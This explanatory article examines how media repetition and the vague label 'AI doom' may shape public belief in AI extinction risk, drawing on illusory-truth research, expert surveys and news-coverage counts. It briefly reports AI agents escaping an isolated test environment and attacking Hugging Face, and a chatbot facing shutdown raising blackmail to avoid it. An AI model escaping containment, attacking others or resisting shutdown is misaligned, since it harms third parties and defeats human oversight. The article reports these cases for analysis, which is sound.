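# How media repetition and vague talk of "AI doom" affect public belief in AI risk

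## The claims, the labels and the question of public belief

Public belief in AI risk is what people outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) think the technology could do to them, their societies and humanity. Pollsters began studying the subject seriously in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public warning about human extinction. Newspapers, broadcasters and social media users have repeated that warning many times since, often alongside warnings about lost jobs or false information, and often under the loose label "AI doom". Psychologists have long studied how repetition and wording affect belief in general, but it is an open question whether their findings help explain what people now tell pollsters about AI. Answering it requires careful wording, because speakers use the same few phrases for quite different events.

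### Four claims that circulate together

The extinction claim is that advanced AI could kill all humans. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes the usual routes: a nuclear war that AI helps to start, an engineered disease, or a "runaway" system that pursues aims its makers never intended. In a bioweapon attack sketched by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, humans plan and carry out the attack with AI's help. Speakers give different time spans, and some give none. There are no past cases to study, so the evidence is indirect. It includes tests of whether a model can help design a pathogen, studies of nuclear command systems, and a good deal of argument about how more capable systems would behave. On nuclear command, RAND's researchers concluded that existing safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch "at present", and that this could change.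 Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose warning on resigning from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 was reported around the world, conceded that he found specific scenarios "very difficult to convey".

Loss of control means that people could no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems they had built. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this claim separately in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Control can also fail briefly and locally, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI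 laboratoří* reports that about 700 agents joined in. An incident like this is direct evidence that control can lapse, but much weaker evidence that it could lapse for good.

People often treat extinction and loss of control as the same thing, and the two do overlap. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses a standard list of four causes of catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races between companies or armies, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AI", which is loss of control. On that list, loss of control is one of several possible causes of extinction. It could also leave humans alive but permanently without a say in their future. The term "existential risk" covers both outcomes.

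Mass job loss would mean that AI did so much work so cheaply that employers stopped paying people for a large share of it. Estimates of when this might happen vary widely with the question asked. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, and that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The researchers who ran it could not fully explain the 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions. Both questions also concern what machines could do, not how many people would be out of work. For this claim, at least, routine statistics on employment and wages can provide evidence for or against it while the change is under way.

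Immediate harms are those AI already causes or is about to cause: biased decisions, misinformation and current job losses. Audits and documented cases can establish these harms one at a time. Job loss also appears among the forecasts, on a far larger scale. The pairing of near and far threats is older than the present wave of news. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. They sorted the negative stories the scholars described into the "existentially spectacular", in which AI takes over, and the "individually threatening", in which it endangers a person's livelihood or safety. The scholars thought the dominant stories misled the public, but Chubb and colleagues did not measure either the stories or what the public believed.

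### The 2023 statement and the researcher surveys

The best-known document in the debate is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it lists pandemics and nuclear war as comparable priorities. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism for extinction. Because it is a claim about priority, a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

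The statement followed a preamble more than twice its length, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, and to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took them seriously. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director Dan Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, then moved on to threats to human existence in the same sentence. It is odd to list disempowerment as an immediate risk, because the survey that commentators most often quote alongside the statement groups it with extinction.

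That survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question asked for the probability that AI progress would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers; by Kauk's calculation, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The press reported little of this detail. IT Brew's *What’s so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported that experts had offered "an average estimate of 5%" for human extinction, which omits disempowerment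 and could lead readers to mistake the median for the mean.

Both numbers are now out of date, because AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median on the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least a 25% chance. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He takes this as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. Although the median doubled, the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion as a whole probably shifted less than a headline about the median would suggest.

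It is also unclear whom the figures represent. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers who find the subject silly may have ignored the invitation, which would push the figures up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that such surveys draw too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts suspects that its survey includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

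The figure "10%" is also used for several different claims. The AI Impacts median covers extinction or disempowerment, with no date. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction alone within the next decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his estimate correctly in the body of the article but shortened it to "this decade" in the summary at the top, which leaves three or four years instead of ten. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or large-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a financial crash could qualify. Someone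 who half-remembers all three reports could easily think that experts keep arriving at the same estimate of the same event.

### Four things called "belief"

Reports that people "believe" AI could end humanity are also ambiguous, because "believe" may refer to any of four measurements.

A researcher can ask people to rate a statement as true or false, usually on a scale. She can also ask for a probability, which in discussions of AI is often called p(doom), whether or not "doom" is defined. She can ask how worried they are, or how important the issue is compared with others, which political scientists call salience. A person's answers to these questions can seem inconsistent without the person being confused. For example, someone who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% should rate "AI will kill all humans" as probably false and "AI could kill all humans" as true. That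 person may or may not be worried about it, and may still think housing costs matter more this year.

AI researchers show the same divergence. In the survey with the 10% median, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open question. The studies do not contradict each other, because their samples and methods differ. But a newspaper could defend reporting either that "half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe" or that "almost no AI researchers worry most about extinction".

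Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured some of these things separately in one audience. They surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and matched the responses of 89 of them. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about priority, but only 57% put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or higher. Confidence in those probabilities was middling, at 2.7 on a scale of 1 to 5. The gap between the measures is useful because it shows that a group can agree almost unanimously about priority while being divided on the odds and unsure of its answers. The levels themselves can't be generalized to the public at large, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the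 study.

Most headline polls ask how likely an outcome is, but in words rather than numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would move beyond human control. "Somewhat likely" might mean 10% to one respondent and 60% to another.

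### The argument about repetition and wording

One explanation of such poll results makes exposure and wording do part of the work. It goes like this:

1. Hearing a claim again makes it seem truer, whatever the evidence for it.
2. The media repeat the extinction claim often enough for this to matter.
3. "AI doom" covers several claims, so belief in one passes to another, or gets counted as belief in another.
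4. Stated public belief in AI extinction therefore partly reflects how often people have met the claim, and in what words.

Psychologists call the effect in the opening premise the illusory truth effect. They usually explain it by processing fluency. A familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The effect concerns truth ratings, the first of the four measurements above. Even if it holds for claims about AI, it would take further evidence to show that repetition also makes people more worried or moves AI up their list of problems.

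The premise about the media depends on what people encounter, which can be far less than editors publish, or more, since newspapers are no longer the only channel. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and got a median of 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what humans have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist. Someone who reads "10%" in the news and then hears it from a chatbot may think a second source has confirmed it, when both figures go back to the same survey.

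The premise about "AI doom" contains two mechanisms that are easy to confuse. The first is psychological. Somebody who has watched AI take over part of her job may find the extinction claim more credible because both go by the same name. The second is a counting error. She says she is afraid of "AI doom", meaning unemployment, and a journalist counts her among the people who expect extinction. This raises the count without changing what she believes. An experiment could detect the psychological mechanism, but finding the counting error requires a close look at the questionnaire.

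A rival explanation is that people have learned something. If one well-placed researcher says AI might kill everyone and another agrees after thinking it through for herself, the second opinion is a reason to take the claim more seriously, but forty outlets carrying the first researcher's post do not count as forty separate reasons. Real news mixes independent opinions with repetition, and it also reports new events that bear directly on the claim, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Harvard talk shows how hard it is to separate the effect of repetition from learning. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their probability afterwards and nobody lowered it, while among the ten self-described experts nobody raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares attribute the overall rise to people updating their beliefs in response to arguments, and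 they may well be right. But the audience heard the claim repeated for an hour along with the arguments for it, and there was no comparison group that heard only one of the two, so the result fits either explanation.

The conclusion includes the word "partly", but the four steps don't establish how large that part is. It could be a few percentage points in a poll or most of the result.

Even if the argument fully succeeded, it would not show that the extinction claim is false. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read a study of it but have heard it many times, and it is true. Repetition should also make dismissals of the extinction claim more believable, whatever the evidence. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told CityNews that the arguments for the doomsday scenarios "don't really hold water"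 and called them "sci-fi". Plenty of other people have said the same.

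## Why a repeated claim seems truer

Almost fifty years of experiments support the idea that hearing a claim again makes it seem truer. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported the effect in 1977, and *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment. Participants judged a list of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). They returned two and four weeks after the first session, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on repeated opinions. In these later sessions, half of the statements were old and half were new. Participants rated the old statements as truer with each session. False statements gained as much as true ones, so participants looking up the answers between sessions can't explain the effect.

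### From ease to belief

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. For example, one statement in Hassan and Barber's materials is that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days. A woman reading it for the first time has to connect an animal, a process and an unfamiliar number. This leaves a trace in her memory, even if she later forgets reading it, so the statement is easier to read the next time. She notices the ease but not its cause. In her experience, statements that were easy to take in have mostly been true, so she treats the ease as a sign that this one is true too.

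Treating repetition as a sign of truth is sensible most of the time. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist who has run many experiments on repetition, points out in Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) that a statement people hear many times is more likely to be true than one they hear for the first time. Children use repetition as a cue by age five. The habit misleads people only when the repeated statement is false.

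Other ways of making a statement easier to process also make it seem truer, as we would expect if repetition works through ease. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when they read them in a clear font or heard them in clear speech, even without repetition. The effect can also reverse. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, mention work in which participants who had learned to associate ease with falsehood rated repeated statements as less true.

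One alternative to the fluency account is that the woman recognises the sentence, thinks "I've heard that somewhere", and treats that familiarity as support. Unlike the fluency account, this requires her to notice that she has met the claim before. Another account, which psychologists call referential theory, is that a statement joins several ideas, repetition strengthens the links between them in memory, and people judge a well-connected set of ideas to be true. This doesn't really compete with fluency, since strong links would also make a statement easier to process, but it does make a separate prediction. According to work that Ye and colleagues discuss, a second statement that uses the same words to mean something different should not make the original seem truer. People may also assume that many others believe a claim they keep hearing, and defer to that apparent consensus.

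### How much each exposure adds

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, which is a small effect by the usual conventions. That figure is corrected for publication bias. The correction was needed because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect, which is hard to believe unless some null results went unpublished. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and still found the effect each time.

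Almost all of this research used three repetitions or fewer, which tells us little about a claim that people meet every week. Hassan and Barber went further. In their first experiment, people saw 50 obscure but accurate trivia statements for four seconds at a time and rated how interesting each one was. Each statement came up one, three, five, seven or nine times. A week later the same people rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The second experiment worked in much the same way with fewer statements and up to 27 showings. These were the average truth ratings:

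| Earlier showings | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The largest increase in truth ratings is between statements people have never seen and those they have seen once. Ratings rise slowly after that, and Hassan and Barber found no statistically significant gain beyond nine showings. They describe the curve as logarithmic.

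In a logarithmic relation, what counts is the ratio between two numbers of exposures, not the difference between them. Let *n* be the number of times a person has met a claim, including the occasion on which she rates it. (Without that last one, a new claim would have *n* = 0, and zero has no logarithm.) Her rating is then

rating = *a* + *b* × log *n*

where *a* is her rating of a new claim and *b* sets how steep the curve is. Doubling *n* always adds the same amount, *b* × log 2, wherever she starts. Going from 1 exposure to 2 therefore adds as much as going from 10 to 20. Suppose that each doubling is worth a quarter of a point. Somebody hearing the claim for the second time gains the quarter point from a single exposure. Somebody who has already heard it ten times needs ten more to gain the same, or a fortieth of a point each on average.

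The ratings level off even faster than the formula predicts. In the second experiment, the first showing doubled the number of encounters from one to two and added 0.62 points. Going from 9 earlier showings to 27 raised the number of encounters from 10 to 28, about one and a half doublings, so at the same rate it should have added about 0.9 points. It added 0.09. Part of the reason may be that ratings near the top of a six-point scale have less room to rise. Hassan and Barber claim only that a logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line, and the data support that.

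If claims about AI follow the same curve, most of the effect of repetition came early, among people who had hardly heard the extinction claim before. Repetition would not easily explain a further rise in belief among people who have heard the claim dozens of times. The Harvard book talk, where newcomers changed their views most, fits this, but newcomers also had the most to learn.

The experiment is limited as a comparison with news because participants sat through 27 showings in little more than an hour, whereas news about AI arrives over months. Hassan and Barber had preliminary results suggesting that repetitions have a larger effect when they are spread over time. If that holds, the curve for real news may be less flat.

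### Claims people find absurd or unwelcome

Trivia about giraffes is at least plausible, but many people find the claim that AI could cause human extinction ridiculous. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that repetition did not make entirely implausible statements, such as "The Earth is a perfect square", seem more accurate, but it did have an effect when statements were even slightly plausible.

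Even that exception may come from how researchers count answers. Suppose that how credible a statement seems varies from person to person, and that people answer "true" only when its credibility passes some threshold. Suppose also that repetition raises credibility by the same amount for every statement, say 0.4 standard deviations. If the average person is right at the threshold, the share answering "true" goes from 50% to about 66%. If the average person is two standard deviations below it, the share goes from about 2% to about 5%. At three standard deviations below, it goes from roughly 0.1% to 0.5%, which is too small a change for an ordinary experiment to detect. Repetition raises credibility equally in all three cases, but only people who were already near the threshold change their answer.

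Psychologists tested the threshold model by showing 503 people half of a set of 80 statements, which ranged from absurd to obvious, and then asking them to mark all 80 as true or not true. Participants accepted 48% of the new statements and 52% of the repeated ones. The increase was largest for statements that about half of the participants accepted and shrank as statements became more widely accepted or rejected, much as the model predicts. These are averages over many people, so they don't show how repetition affects an individual who finds a particular claim laughable.

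The public as a whole finds the extinction claim far more plausible than the claim that the Earth is square. In the YouGov survey, about half of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least somewhat likely. This suggests that the claim is in the middle range of plausibility, where repetition has its most visible effect.

People may also resist a claim because it contradicts what they already believe. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested this with climate change, a subject on which many people hold strong views, in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. They kept 172 participants across two experiments, after excluding many who had looked up answers or failed a check for automated responses. The main analysis covers only the 157 who endorsed climate science. Participants saw a mixture of claims consistent with the views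 of climate scientists, claims consistent with those of climate sceptics, and claims about the weather. Fifteen minutes later, after some unrelated reading and puzzles, they rated old and new claims from 1 to 6.

The supporters of climate science preferred the scientists' claims. But in the second experiment, seeing sceptical claims once before raised their average rating of those claims from 3.18 to 3.78, slightly above the 3.70 they gave to new claims from their own side. The effect held among the participants most alarmed about climate change, and even for claims that participants had themselves classified as sceptical.

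This experiment is probably the closest of these to the AI debate, because it concerns a large, contested threat with a scientific literature. Jiang and colleagues had too few climate sceptics to determine how sceptics respond when scientists' claims are repeated, and they warn that a more confrontational presentation might provoke more resistance.

### One voice or many

People rarely hear a claim about AI twice in the same words, because journalists rewrite it and different people pass it on. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio tested whether this variation affects how true a repeated claim seems. They ran three experiments with 718 Americans, using real news headlines, including one about cocaine found in a shipment of bananas at grocery stores.

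Pillai and Fazio detected no added effect on belief from varying the wording or source of a repeated headline in any of their experiments. In the first, people saw a headline three times, either in the same words or in three versions from different outlets, and then rated how true it seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. New headlines averaged 3.64, headlines repeated word for word 3.84, and paraphrased ones 3.81. The second experiment kept the wording the same and showed a photograph of the supposed sharer beside each headline, either one person three times or three different people. The third compared headlines repeated word for word by one person, which averaged 3.81, with headlines that three people each worded differently, which averaged 3.82. New headlines in that experiment averaged 3.64.

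The results fit poorly with the idea that people believe repeated claims because they infer a consensus. If they did, hearing a claim from three people should be more convincing than hearing it repeatedly from one. The results also suggest that a repeated statement is easier to process because its meaning is familiar, since people who had already met an idea found it more believable even in a wording they had never seen. Ye and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between repeating a claim verbatim and repeating its gist.

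Repetition did affect what people thought others believed. In the third experiment, Pillai and Fazio asked participants what share of social media users would believe each headline. The average answer was 56.2% for new headlines, 60.0% for those that one person had repeated, and 59.9% for those that three people had shared. Participants only vaguely remembered who had shared which headline. On average, they estimated 1.84 sharers for headlines from one person and 2.11 for headlines from three.

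The worry about forty outlets carrying one researcher's post therefore looks justified. The same failure to keep track of sources works against anyone who has reached a conclusion independently, because listeners may give two separate experts no more credit than one expert who speaks twice. However, the sharers in these experiments were anonymous strangers, and Pillai and Fazio think people may keep better track of sources they know or trust. They also point to earlier research in which people did respond to consensus when somebody stated it outright, for example as the percentage of climate scientists who agree. A headline about what "half of AI researchers" think may persuade people in this way, without any help from fluency.

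If repeating a claim in different words works as well as repeating it verbatim, a language model can easily supply the rewordings. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used messages from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19. It compared "CopyPasta", the same message posted repeatedly, with "AIPasta", many versions of the message rewritten by ChatGPT. A representative sample of 1,200 Americans read CopyPasta, AIPasta or, as a control, unrelated posts.

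AIPasta raised people's estimates of how many others believed the campaign's broad claim by about 1.7 points compared with the control group. CopyPasta raised them by 1.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The difference between the two groups wasn't significant either, so the experiment can't show that AIPasta's paraphrases work better than CopyPasta's exact copies. Neither kind of repetition had a significant overall effect on belief. In an exploratory analysis, AIPasta increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats.

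The lack of an effect on belief deserves some weight, because these were real political messages and the sample was much larger than most. Dash and colleagues offer two explanations. Most participants disbelieved the claims from the start, with averages between 2.5 and 2.9 out of 6. And each person rated only repeated claims or only new ones on a topic, whereas most studies mix the two. People may notice that a repeated claim is easier to process only when they can compare it with new ones. In daily life people meet old and new claims together, so the usual mixed design may be more realistic. But explaining why heavy news readers believe something that light readers don't means comparing separate groups, and the evidence from such comparisons is thin. Ye and colleagues found only five results from designs of that sort, and together they were compatible with no effect.

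Repetition can also make a claim less believable. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who had people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The statement that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared in the interview between one and seven times. Repetition made the statement more believable in one respect, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker wanted to persuade them, which lowered their trust and their belief in the statement. People who hear the same campaigner or chief executive repeat a warning in every interview may react the same way.

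### From trivia to human extinction

None of these experiments was designed to test claims about AI. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, note that researchers have mostly used trivia and general knowledge. The range has widened, and *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists rumours, opinions, moral judgments, fake news, product claims and health information among the kinds of claim that show the effect. Claims about AI probably show it too. But applying the finding to the extinction claim is still an inference, and that claim is unusual in ways that could matter.

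Repetition may make a forecast of AI doom seem truer even though nobody can look up the answer. The trivia experiments worked because participants didn't know the answers, and they couldn't check them in the laboratory either. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.31 for statements that can't be verified at all, such as opinions and meaningless sentences. That isn't significantly different from the effect for true or false statements, though it rests on only 12 results. However, these experiments measured ratings of truth, whereas the sensible response to a forecast is a probability. We don't know whether a person who moves half a point towards "true" would also raise her p(doom), or by how much.

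The claim is also frightening, but Ye and colleagues did not include how frightening the statements were among the features of the experiments they compared. They did find that when people judged whether a statement was true on first meeting it, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people had merely read the statement, the effect was 0.47. Fear could therefore weaken the effect by making people stop and ask whether everyone might really die, although some studies suggest that this protection wears off after about two days. People who scroll past the same claim in a headline don't get that protection. Some people may also grow tired of warnings, which depends as much on who gives them as on how often.

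Another difference is that news stories often include someone who disagrees. The evidence on this from other subjects is strong but hard to apply. Ye and colleagues looked at studies in which participants received some sign that a statement was false. On average the effect reversed, to −0.18, meaning that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Telling people afterwards which statements had been false worked best. Phrases such as "it is unlikely that" also reversed the effect, while simple labels made no reliable difference. However, some of these comparisons rest on fewer than ten results, and Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which the effect persisted despite both doubtful phrasing and an explicit warning that the source was unreliable.

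When a security expert tells a reporter that doomsday arguments are unsound, the rebuttal should have less effect than the corrections in the laboratory, perhaps a good deal less. A researcher who tells participants that a trivia statement is false is giving them the answer, while the security expert is giving an opinion. The article probably quotes another expert who thinks the opposite, so readers have to decide between them.

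Repetition has a smaller effect on belief in news headlines than in trivia, 0.17 against 0.41 in Ye and colleagues' analysis. Ye and colleagues suggest that people may read news on social media more cautiously, and that many of the headlines were less ambiguous than trivia. If claims about AI behave like headlines, repetition makes them seem modestly truer. In Pillai and Fazio's experiments, the increase after three showings was at most a fifth of a point on a scale from 1 to 6. An increase that small could still change a poll result if many people are close to the line between "somewhat likely" and "not very likely". It is less plausible as the main reason someone who once dismissed AI risk is now very worried about it.

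### Repeated denials

Repetition should also make dismissals of the extinction claim seem truer. A slogan such as "AI doom is hype" may even have an advantage, since its four words are easier to process than the long question AI Impacts asked researchers. The slogan is at least as vague as the term "AI doom" itself. A listener can take it to deny that AI could kill everyone, that mass unemployment is coming, or that today's systems deserve the excitement, and repetition could make all of these denials feel more familiar.

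The climate experiments are the best guide to what happens when people hear both sides. In the second experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that one earlier exposure raised the truth ratings of scientists' claims by 0.86 points and of sceptics' claims by 0.60. The gap between these increases was too small to be statistically reliable. People who had met both kinds of claim rated both as truer than new ones, rather than becoming neutral or siding with either.

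The effect of denying a claim is less clear. "AI will not kill all humans" contains every word of "AI will kill all humans", so hearing it may make the original easier to process. On the fluency account, a sceptic who keeps denying the claim could therefore make it seem truer. On the referential account he shouldn't, because the two sentences connect the same ideas in opposite ways. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* presents evidence that people can come to see repeated information as more fake, as well as more true. Somebody who meets the extinction claim mainly in articles that call it a marketing trick might find it less believable each time.

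Repetition can therefore directly tilt public opinion towards the extinction claim only if people hear the claim more often than its denial, or if they started hearing it more recently, so that each repetition still makes it seem much truer. It could also do so indirectly, through an availability cascade, if people who overestimate how many others believe the claim go on to repeat it. Either way, the effect depends on what the news has carried since 2023 and how much of it people have taken in.

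## News attention and the spread of alarm

Newspapers have written less about human extinction than readers might expect from the phrase "AI doom". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the widest count, covering English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers collected 42,853 articles about AI and used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each one and sort them into categories. The model found harms in 16,312 of them.

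| Kind of risk | Share of the articles with any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, hate speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks. Economic harms such as lost jobs appeared in 25.3% of the articles, three and a half times as often as existential risk. About one in 36 of all 42,853 articles about AI mentioned existential risk.

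Someone who read one of these articles a day would see existential risk mentioned about ten times a year, and a threat to jobs or the economy about 35 times. Ten times a year isn't much, but the experiments on repetition suggest that it could be enough to affect belief. In the trivia experiment with 27 showings, truth ratings had almost stopped rising after nine.

The count is rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls. The count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph nobody read, and it excludes television and social media. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting against their own on 1,060 harms, they judged about 15% of its labels plainly wrong. The period it covers also ends almost two years before the events of September 2026.

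Right-leaning outlets wrote about existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. Among regions, Europe and the Middle East had the highest share, at 9.0%, compared with 6.7% in North America. The same team looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), using a different set of categories. In that study, 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones dealt with "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This category includes chatbots with weak guardrails as well as extinction, so the higher figures aren't evidence of far more coverage of extinction. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote mainly about failures such as weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Right-leaning outlets also gave the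 least attention to social, economic and environmental harms, which appeared in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 36.7% on the left.

Concern about losing control of AI was growing in the news before the present wave of coverage. Fast and Horvitz documented it in an analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026).

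### Paid videos

Campaigners have recently begun paying to put the claim in front of people who don't read AI news. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Groups in the same movement now sponsor creators on YouTube and TikTok. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

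The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks if 60% of what they make in that time is about AI's impact on society. That topic includes automation at work as well as catastrophe, so these programmes don't only fund content that repeats the extinction claim. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

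If repetition works as it does in the laboratory, campaigns like these should most affect viewers who have hardly heard the claim before, and a science or book channel has many such viewers. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports the videos' view counts, which don't show what viewers believed afterwards.

The safety groups' opponents have money too. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have labelled these groups "doomers". David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI.

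### How attention could produce alarm

Repetition can make people more likely to believe a statement even when no one finds it interesting. Writers on AI often confuse this illusory truth effect with several other mechanisms that depend on attention.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in 1972, after studying the press in an American election campaign. Agenda-setting can work without anyone believing a particular claim. A voter who sees AI in the news every day may come to consider it a major issue while dismissing every prediction in the stories. People can also believe a claim about AI without considering the issue a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% said AI was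 likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents put AI among their top two issues, so most of the 27% did not.

The availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who have just seen pictures of a plane crash tend to overestimate the danger of flying. The illusory truth effect also involves ease, but it is the ease of taking in a familiar statement (processing fluency) rather than of recalling or imagining an event. One vivid film could therefore make an event seem more likely without any repetition.

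Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people have to imagine one from films, scenarios or smaller incidents. Drew Spartz, an AI safety YouTuber, told the Berkeley audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. The video flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. That title probably gives people a more memorable picture than any estimate of the odds of extinction would.

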